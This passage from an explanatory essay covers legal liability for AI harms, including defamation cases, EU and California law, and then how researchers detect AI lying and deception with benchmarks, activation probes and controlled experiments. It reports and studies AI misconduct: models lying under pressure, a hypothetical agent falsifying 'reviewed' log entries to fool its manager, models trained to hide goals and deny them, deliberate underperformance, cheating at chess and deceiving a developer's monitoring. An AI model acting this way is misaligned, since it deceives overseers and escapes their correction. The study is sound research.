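3. If those laws applied unchanged when a program caused the harm, the people using the program might escape liability.
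4. Nobody should get a lower duty of care by using a program in place of a human agent.
5. Therefore, the law should hold the people and companies behind the program to objective standards.

The first premise is disputable because some definitions of intent would cover a goal-directed agent. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it. An agent with intentions still couldn't pay compensation or go to prison, so the people using it could escape liability unless the law attributed its intentions to them. Gervais and Nay would have the law do this, while Ayres and Balkin would mostly remove the need for it.

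Ayres and Balkin suggest two ways to apply laws about intent to AI programs. A court can ascribe an intention, as American tort law does when it treats people who know that a result is substantially certain as if they had wanted it. Or it can ignore intention and apply a standard of conduct. Where a law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and deploy the program. Stricter standards would still apply, so a company that used AI to manage clients' money as a fiduciary would owe them the highest level of care.

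For design and training, they use as their model the law on defective products, which weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. The manager who raised the messaging service's threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 saved $20,356 on reviews and left 15 more real threats unread. If an attack does $10 million of harm and 1 in 200 people who write such threats carry them out, the expected harm from the 15 threats is $750,000. Even if reviewers could have prevented only a tenth of that harm, the $75,000 prevented would be more than three times the saving. A court could find the change unreasonable without evidence of what the manager wanted, although it would have to decide that a reasonable manager would have known roughly these figures.

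Ayres and Balkin also explain why many laws depend on a person's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the speaker had some awareness of how others would take the messages. Without that requirement, people unsure where the legal line falls might not say things they have a right to say. This concern does not apply to a program, which has no such right to protect and does not hold back for fear of prosecution.

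Fear of lawsuits could lead a chatbot's maker to block lawful answers that users want. Ayres and Balkin reply that a speaker who defames a public figure with actual malice gets no protection just because listeners want to hear the claim. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because the subjective test exists to protect honest mistakes, and a chatbot's users might benefit from that protection as much as a newspaper's readers do.

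### Defamation by a chatbot

In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin imagine a user who asks a language model to list someone's crimes and gets an invented list, with dates. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with actual malice, and they compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than to a reckless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test the system and fix new problems as they appeared. They would also have to warn users about a heightened risk of defamatory output, but a warning would not excuse a careless design.

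The people who use the model do have intentions, so ordinary defamation law would still apply to them, with some adjustments. If someone wrote a prompt to get damaging claims about a public figure, whether true or not, Ayres and Balkin would count that as actual malice.

A Georgia court decided a similar case in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl confirmed within 90 minutes that this was wrong. Walters sued, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

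The judge gave three grounds, which Eric Goldman's blog, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), quotes at length:

- **Meaning:** a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT could invent things and had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. ChatGPT had also warned Riehl that it could not open the link to the complaint, according to a commentary from AEI, an American think tank.
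- **Fault:** Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. As a public figure he also needed actual malice, and he did not challenge an expert's evidence that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce errors.
- **Damage:** Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him. He could not get punitive damages either, as Loeb & Loeb (2025) explain, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

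The court looked for malice in OpenAI, not in ChatGPT, so it didn't need a theory of machine belief. OpenAI's warnings showed that it knew some of ChatGPT's statements would be false, but they didn't show that it knew the statement about Walters was false.

Walters also argued that releasing a system known to invent facts was negligent in itself. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer would have to pay for every mistake however careful it had been.

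Walters would probably still have lost under Ayres and Balkin's approach, because he had no evidence of careless design and had suffered no loss. But a public figure who showed that an inexpensive filter would have caught invented accusations of crime could win without proving that anyone at OpenAI knew of, or doubted, the statement. The approach would also change how a court assesses the company's care. Goldman's blog points out that courts measure a company as large as OpenAI against an industry standard that the company more or less sets itself. A test based on product design could compare ChatGPT with a feasible safer version instead of with competitors' products.

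Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports a brief in which Walters called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who repeats a rumour while admitting that it may be untrue. The comparison is fair for readers who believe the rumour despite the disclaimer. The ruling relied heavily on what Riehl knew, so it helps OpenAI less against a claim involving an inexperienced user who ignored the warnings and believed the answer.

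### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on defective products, makes manufacturers liable without proof of intent or negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while the rules from 1985 still govern older ones. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither law, because the old rules covered only products marketed before then. A correction in May 2026 changed the date, but the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the original wording.

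The directive expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, any ability it has to keep learning after release, and, if it is meant to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so.

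That last factor could matter to the messaging classifier, whose purpose is arguably to prevent violence. The classifier worked for the account that scored 0.93, because the flag reached the queue and the failure was the service's. A victim of the attacker who scored 0.12 and never entered the queue would have a better argument that the classifier was defective. The maker could reply that nobody has a right to expect a classifier to catch every threat, and that the directive does not treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists. The court would have to decide how many misses are too many, but not what the classifier or its maker believed.

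Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Several rules make this easier when the manufacturer has most of the evidence:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has presented a plausible claim. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.
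- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the victim shows that what the court is to presume is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. In the messaging case, they would put pressure on the manufacturer because only it can test its own disclaimer. If it refused to release the test results for the missed account, it would have to prove that its classifier was not defective.

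A manufacturer also escapes liability if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. It does not matter what its own engineers knew. If published research had already shown how to find threats that a final score misses, the manufacturer could not use the defence by saying it had never read that research. The relevant period extends past launch for software the manufacturer still controls, so later research can weaken the defence.

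Disclaimers have limited effect under the directive. The product's labelling and instructions affect how much safety people can expect, but no contract can exclude the manufacturer's liability to an injured person. That liability is not reduced if a third party, such as the attacker, also caused the harm. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of personal data files. It does not cover damage to reputation, so it would not have helped Walters.

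The EU's AI Act applies an objective test before anyone is hurt. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A provider cannot satisfy this duty by saying that nobody on its staff thought of the misuse. If the Act classed the messaging classifier as high-risk, its maker would probably have to plan for customers who read 0.93 as a 93% chance of violence, because people make that mistake often enough for a careful company to expect it.

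### California's limit on blaming the AI

Air Canada tried to treat its chatbot as responsible for its own conduct. California barred a similar argument in civil cases with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (California Legislature, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in October 2025. Under the law, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

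The law does not make these defendants automatically liable. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The service whose agent closes threat files to keep its queue short could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen this behaviour, and the victim could respond with the results of a simple test that the service never ran.

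In court, the argument that an agent acted autonomously can sound like the argument that its behaviour was unforeseeable, because a company may use the first as evidence for the second. But autonomy alone no longer ends the inquiry, so the evidence has to concern what the company could have predicted. A company that gives an agent a wide choice of methods can expect it to choose some that nobody planned.

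### Machine conduct in human terms

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *SB 53* (2025), regulates developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretence) "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

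Comparing a model's conduct to a human's works only if someone decides what the imagined human was thinking. California, for example, defines murder as an unlawful killing with malice aforethought. Nothing the model does could be murder if the human is assumed to have no state of mind, but every fatal malfunction could be if the human is assumed to have the one the crime requires. A regulator therefore has to infer a state of mind from the model's conduct, and the behavioural criterion suits that task best.

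Suppose an agent gets computing time by falsely telling a supplier that its company has approved the purchase. A human who knew the claim was false could be guilty of theft by false pretence, but one who had misread an email would have made a mistake. An examiner could check whether the agent treats the purchase as approved in its other decisions. If it enters the cost in the approved budget, a mistake is the better explanation. If it hides the cost from the finance department, the comparison with theft is much stronger. This example is far too small to count as catastrophic, but the same reasoning would apply to one that did.

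SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". One category covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and must not occur in a test designed to provoke it. This is the only category that requires no harm. Legislators had narrowed some of the others to incidents that cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Whether a developer must report a near miss can therefore depend on what "deceptive" means.

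The words "to subvert" suggest a purpose, so an inaccurate log caused by a formatting error should not qualify, although an overseer could read "deceptive techniques" as covering any output that misleads the developer. The behavioural criterion would support a report if the log was wrong only when an accurate one would have exposed a forbidden action. Evidence under the representational criterion, such as an internal state that represents the true events and contributes to the false log, would strengthen the case. Normally, only the developer can obtain that evidence, and the developer must also make the report.

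The reporting deadline also depends on a mental state, in this case the developer's. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, or 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act does not define discovery. Suppose an automated monitor flags a false log, and no employee reads the flag for a month. If discovery requires human awareness, the 15 days start when an employee reads the flag. Under the functional criterion, they start when the monitor raises it, provided such flags normally lead staff to investigate. A regulator has good reason to prefer the functional reading, because otherwise a company could delay its deadline by leaving alerts unread.

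A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also depends partly on the developer's state of mind, because it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer whose own tests showed that its model could deceive people would have difficulty claiming the exemption if it then announced that the model could not. Large developers that break the act's rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue to recover them.

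The first major test of the reporting rules exposed a gap. The state said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Under the statute, a break-in that injures nobody is reportable only if it causes catastrophic damage or involves deceiving the developer. In November 2026 state officials recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Officials could use a shutdown power without first deciding whether a model meant to do anything, which matters when they have only hours to act.

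*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### Legal duties for AI agents

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose imposing legal duties on AI agents themselves. They call an entity with duties a "legal actor" and argue that it need not have rights or be a legal person. The law already protects some entities that have few duties or none, such as young children, so they see no logical obstacle to giving an entity duties without rights.

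The proposal is mainly that agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be designed to refuse illegal orders from the people they work for. It compares such an agent to a knife that could detect an imminent murder and retract its blade. Requiring the knife to do so would be reasonable, even though the stabber would still be to blame. Developers and users would likewise remain responsible for their agents. The proposal would add most where ordinary liability is weak, as in government, where officials are often immune from lawsuits.

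Most legal duties involve some mental state, so O'Keefe and colleagues have to answer Ayres and Balkin's premise that AI systems lack intentions. They reply that much of what the law means by intention is functional, such as a disposition to take steps that further a goal and avoid steps that frustrate it. They add that policymakers can choose whichever way of inferring mental states best protects society, without settling what those states are. Courts could consider an agent's instructions, behaviour, written reasoning and, as the science improves, internal activity.

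One of their suggested rules is that an AI "knows" any information that someone entered into it during use. The rule would be easy to apply but is too broad, because the messaging classifier would count as knowing about every threat it processed, including those it scored near zero. They also suggest using written reasoning, but acknowledge that it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

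### Accidents and malice

Critics can object that objective tests treat an accident and a malicious act alike. A company that missed one bug could owe a victim the same compensation as a company that sold software it knew to be dangerous. This is often acceptable for compensation, since the victim's injuries are the same. It is harder to accept for punishment, because people generally think that someone who meant to do harm deserves a heavier penalty.

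Ayres and Balkin's approach keeps part of this distinction. They would apply ordinary defamation law to a person who uses a chatbot to defame a rival, because that person still has an intention. But they would judge the people who design and run a program by whether they took reasonable care, not by their purpose or knowledge. If a court applied this test to a designer who built a program to hurt people, it would overlook the designer's intent, which is the most important fact about the case. Legislators could avoid this by using the objective test as a minimum and keeping heavier penalties for people whose intent prosecutors can prove.

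Objective tests do not remove mental states from a case completely. O’Keefe and colleagues point out that courts judging whether someone acted reasonably often consider what that person actually knew. A reviewer who had heard from the victim that morning would have to take more care with the attacker's file than one who had not.

The distinction also matters for repairing a system. If an agent closes threat files because it misreads dates, its developer can fix the code that handles dates. That fix won't stop an agent that closes files to keep the queue short, and the agent may also find another way to shorten the queue. A safety regulator therefore needs to know which explanation is right, though a victim's lawyer may not.

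### Offences that require intent

Some offences make little sense without intent. Taking someone else's suitcase at an airport is theft only if the person means to steal it. Attempts are even harder to judge without intent, because there may be no harm for a court to measure. If an agent sends a bank a false invoice and the bank blocks the payment, nobody has lost money. Whether this was attempted fraud or a clerical error depends on why the agent sent the invoice.

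Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This presumption is too broad for language models, because everyone can foresee that they will sometimes state falsehoods, and a court could therefore treat every invented fact as a lie. The tort rule they cite is narrower, since it requires the person to know that the result is certain or substantially certain. In a shorter version of the essay, Ayres and Balkin tie the presumption to what the actors know ("the state of their knowledge"). That would exclude many honest errors, but a court would again have to decide what the program knew.

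A law can also replace the offence with a duty to prevent the conduct. Ayres and Balkin cite a US Senate bill from December 2023 that would have removed the requirement to prove a state of mind in securities law and imposed strict liability, except on those who took reasonable steps to prevent the violation. They suggest a similar rule for copyright, under which AI companies could claim fair use only if they took reasonable steps, such as filtering output that copies training material.

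A duty of this kind suits companies better than a presumption about what their programs intended. After the blocked invoice, a regulator could fine the agent's owner for having no check on outgoing invoices, even though nobody lost money. The regulator would not have to accuse the owner of fraud, and prosecutors could reserve that charge for cases where someone at the company knew the invoices were false.

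## How each criterion changes the detection of AI deception

A false invoice is fraud only if someone meant to deceive the bank. Similarly, under California's SB 53, a developer may have to report a model that deceives the developer but not one that makes a mistake. An auditor who finds a false output therefore has to determine whether it was deception or a mistake. The three criteria for belief lead to different tests, which support different conclusions.

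### Error, lying, misleading and deception

Someone who makes an error says something false but believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement can be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by saying that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied, although nobody ends up with a false belief about where the comrade is.

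People can also mislead with statements they believe. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering, and a test that checks only for false statements will miss it.

According to *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers deny that a liar must intend to deceive. Dropping that condition makes lies easier to study in AI systems, because an examiner needs evidence only of what the system believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them.

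Definitions of deception differ in a similar way. Ward and other researchers proposed one in 2023 that requires intention, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) restates it. One party deceives another about a claim if:

1. it intentionally causes the other party's decision;
2. the other party has a false belief about the claim;
3. it does not believe the claim itself.

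In the example war game, a weak army defends its position as a strong one would, so the opponent does not attack. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat. It therefore defends to influence the opponent's decision.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception by its effect. An AI system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than truth. The system need not have beliefs or goals. One of their examples is CICERO, a program Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. After its infrastructure failed for ten minutes, CICERO told another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), refers instead to "self-beneficial outcomes", so an overseer must decide what benefits a system.

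| Term | Must the speaker disbelieve the claim? | Must the speaker have an intention? | Must someone be misled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | No, the speaker believes it | No | No |
| Knowing falsehood | Yes | No | No |
| Lie, traditional definition | Yes | Yes, that the listener believe it | No |
| Misleading true statement | No, the speaker believes it | Yes, that the listener draw a false conclusion | No |
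| Deception by belief and intent | The speaker must at least not believe it | Yes, to cause the other party's decision | Yes |
| Deception by effect | No | No | Yes, systematically |

### A classifier that reports 0.1

Suppose the messaging classifier gives an account a score of 0.1, although the evidence in its inner layers supports 0.9. One such case is just a wrong output, because Park and colleagues require a systematic pattern for deception.

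Now suppose auditors find 200 such accounts, of which 180 belong to advertisers. The maker had adjusted the classifier to reduce complaints, and advertisers complained most. Managers at the service see the scores and conclude that advertisers almost never make threats. The classifier is deceptive by the effect definition. It regularly produces a false belief because the maker trained it to avoid complaints as well as to be accurate.

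The definition that requires belief and intent gives the opposite answer. The classifier might meet the condition of not believing that the accounts are harmless, since its inner layers indicate threats. But it does not intentionally cause anyone's decision, because it would give the same messages a score of 0.1 whatever the managers were going to do. An engineer who noticed the pattern and kept it to please advertisers could be deceiving the service through the classifier.

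The effect definition is enough for a regulator deciding whether the maker must repair the classifier, but it can't support an accusation of fraud. It is also very broad, since Park and colleagues count a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its users as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) excludes that habit from its definition because developers can measure and reduce it without deciding what the chatbot intends.

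### Comparing statements with elicited beliefs

MASK, a test that Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, introduced, applies the behavioural criterion to lying. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For a typical example, the examiners take these steps:

1. They give the model a prompt in which honesty conflicts with some other aim, and record what it says about the claim.
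2. They ask about the claim three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
3. They use another language model to convert each response into a position on the claim, and a program compares the positions.

A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest.

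Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available in early 2025. The lie rates they list range from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the method still applies.

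The headline honesty score is 1 minus the lie rate, so a model that always avoided the question would get a perfect score. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at least 27% of cases must therefore have been evasions or cases without a consistent belief. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automated result 86.4% of the time. That agreement is high enough to compare Grok 2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but too low to establish that a model lied in a particular conversation.

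MASK also doesn't test intention, although Ren and colleagues include it in their definition of lying. They rely on prompts in which someone could plausibly use the output to mislead people. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of prompt, including fabricated statistics and requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods. In one kind, the prompt itself supplies the facts, so the examiners assume the model believes them without asking it.

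Smith and colleagues object to one such example. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about an incident at a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent snapping to attention, and assured the President that everything was secure. Under MASK, this reply would count as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether the MASK prompts resembled ones from real use. Most models rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users, though Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models more suspicious.

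Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obviously fictional prompts, and they report that models acknowledged their lies when asked afterwards. These acknowledgments are good evidence against the suggestion that the models had made errors. They are weaker evidence of an intention to deceive, because an actor would also agree after a performance that their lines were false.

### Reading deception from activations

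Under the representational criterion, an examiner looks inside the model for a sign that it represents its own statement as false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a widely used deception probe in 2025. They trained it on a model's activations as the model completed factual statements under instructions either to be honest or to deceive. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

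Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the released code did not set the threshold as described. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used a separate group of calibration samples to set the threshold. The described method used the average score for each sample, but the code pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the samples. Correcting the threshold reduced detection on a set of role-playing examples from 96% to 73.2%.

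Cooney and colleagues then tried several detectors on lies that a prompt told or encouraged a model to tell, and on lies by models trained to hide something. One of the trained models had learned that its user was a woman. It used the feminine form "allée" when asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Using information while denying knowledge of it is much better evidence of a hidden belief than a false statement alone.

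The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks lies above honest answers.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
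| Probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On lies that models were trained to tell, the Goldowsky-Dill probe ranked answers fairly well, but it barely beat guessing when Cooney and colleagues classified the answers using a threshold set on ordinary conversations. An auditor who sets the threshold the same way may learn little from whether the probe flags an answer, even if the scores contain useful information.

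A language model that read the tested models' written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the hidden belief appeared in that reasoning, which favoured this detector.

### Role-play and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses from three models. At first, the truthful answers followed a standard assistant prompt and the false ones followed a prompt describing the character. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers removed this clue by placing both answers after the same character prompt.

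In Llama 3.3 70B, this lowered the AUROC of one Goldowsky-Dill probe from 0.86 to 0.44 and that of the "Did you lie?" probe from 0.90 to 0.33, both worse than guessing. Another experiment suggested that the probes failed because they had partly learned to detect whether a model was following instructions. The researchers asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate "[11]" as more truthful.

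A new probe, trained on examples where truth and obedience conflict, scored 0.98 on the character test under both arrangements. This is encouraging, but other hidden clues may remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for misleading clues almost perfectly, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained more elaborate probes on a much larger dataset of 163,016 conversations. Most of their training examples were statements that contradicted something earlier in the same conversation, so anyone could label them without knowing the model's beliefs. They then tested the probes on eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. On five of them, the probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00. On the other three, the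 AUROC was 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63.

These results counter some of the earlier pessimism, because they include the kind of model on which Cooney and colleagues had found probes weak. But a much simpler method did about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for one of their best probes. An auditor should therefore check what a probe adds beyond the model's answer probabilities.

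One of the eight models steered business customers' questions about computer chips towards a fictional supplier called Bird Labs and denied doing so, but behaved normally with users of the free version. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. The model also denied having this goal when free users asked about it, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona serving free users might "believe" that it has no such goal.

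By their definition, the denials to free users may not be lies. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the default assistant believes, so a conspiracy theorist character lies even if its statements fit the character's beliefs. Two auditors with the same probe readings could disagree about whether a lie occurred, so each would have to say whether they attribute the belief to the model, the persona or the conversation.

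### Testing whether a falsehood serves a goal

Under the functional criterion, an examiner looks at what a false statement does for the system. Smith and colleagues illustrate the difference with animals. A stick insect's body fools predators whatever the insect does. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is a better explanation than a plan to mislead. A bluffing poker player is different, because they would stop if the opponent could see the cards.

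An examiner can put an AI system through similar changes. Suppose the agent that manages the messaging service's queue closes some threat files unread and records them as "reviewed". The examiner runs copies of the agent in three settings, with these invented results:

| Setting | False "reviewed" entries per 100 unread closures |
|---|---|
| The manager judges the agent by the log | 40 |
| The manager does not use the log | 6 |
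| The manager uses the log but can also see which files the agent opened | 5 |

If all three rates were about 40, the likely cause would be a habit or a fault, such as a form that fills in "reviewed" automatically. The drop in the second setting suggests that the false entries depend on a reward. The third setting is more informative because the reward remains but the manager can no longer be fooled. The best explanation of all three results is that the agent makes false entries to influence what the manager believes.

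Training could still have produced a reflex that responds to particular words in the prompt. The Bird Labs model's behavior changed with its audience because the researchers had trained it to respond to a customer label, so this change alone does not show a plan. The examiner should vary how the manager learns the truth, including in ways unlikely to have appeared in training. The more of these variations the agent responds to appropriately, the less plausible a simple reflex becomes.

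*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research. In one condition, they also told it that nobody would deploy it if more than half of its answers were correct, and it did worse. The comparison suggests that the wrong answers served a purpose. But the researchers supplied both the goal and the reason for failing, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would hide its abilities without such a prompt.

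### The shortage of confirmed examples

To measure how often a detector is wrong, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks such examples. A false statement may be a reflex or part of a role, and a prompt meant to induce a lie may have changed the model's belief instead.

When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini claimed to be Qwen and was hard to talk out of it. This did not happen when they told it to "pretend". Under MASK prompts, a request to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini normally identifies itself correctly might therefore be mislabelling a sincere statement.

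Some labels are wrong simply because the test's answer key is wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked a published test that labels a model as lying if it answers a question correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. Their automated reviewer disagreed with the answer key in 34% of the cases labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest. A detector that correctly classified a mislabeled case would have been scored as wrong.

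Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the shortage:

- **Look for known falsehoods instead of deception.** This removes the need to prove intent, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.
- **Use the model's written reasoning.** An explicit plan to mislead is good evidence today. But the reasoning may leave things out, and a detector tested only on written plans may not work on unwritten ones.
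- **Train a belief into a model.** Researchers then have to check that the training produced a belief and not just a habit of saying certain things.
- **Study cases from real use.** Actions give more evidence of belief than conversation does, but real cases have more possible explanations.
- **Hope that detectors trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones.** They may, but nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic lies.

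Cooney and colleagues add that the problem is partly circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can find. They surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs in question.

Hollinsworth and colleagues reply by accepting three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the conversation clearly establishes it, the model affirms it once the examiner removes the pressure, or the model's training required it to absorb the fact. These criteria make labels easier to check, and the first avoids most of the difficulty, but the last is the weakest. When their probe scored only 0.63 on a model trained to fail at mathematics, they argued that the model might not believe it had that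 goal. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, which gave their argument some support. But researchers who blame a detector's failures on the labels need evidence from another method, because otherwise no result could count against the detector.

### The critique of scheming research

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers did not intend. Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe caused excitement by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Later the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs. Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes,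 missing control conditions, unclear theories and unjustified talk of what models want or understand.

In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Park and colleagues present this as strategic deception. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, and that the full prompts are not public. The model still produced a false statement that helped with its task, but the story is poor evidence of how often a model would do this unprompted.

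They also object to loose counting. In a study of chess, the model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which they accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. In other studies, a menacing story may make an ordinary result look alarming. For example, a model given conflicting instructions about whether to shut down may waver, just as it might between two desserts to recommend.

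One reply to this critique is that an anecdote can show that a model is capable of something, even if it doesn't show how often the model does it, and some of the criticised researchers claimed no more than that. Park and colleagues answer the objection about role-play by arguing that a model in a deceptive role can still mislead people and cause harm. Smith and colleagues defend talking about what a model "thinks" when this helps predict its behaviour. These replies justify precautions against deceptive behaviour, but a finding that a particular model meant to deceive someone requires the controlled comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they want better evidence partly because they take the risk seriously.

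### From a deception score to knowledge

A deception detector is itself a classifier with a confidence score, so an auditor who relies on one has the same problem as the reviewer who saw 0.93. If a probe gives a model's denial a score of 0.95, the auditor has to find out what the score measures and whether anyone has calibrated it for this model and this kind of question. A probe that partly detects obedience could give a high score to an honest answer that broke an instruction.

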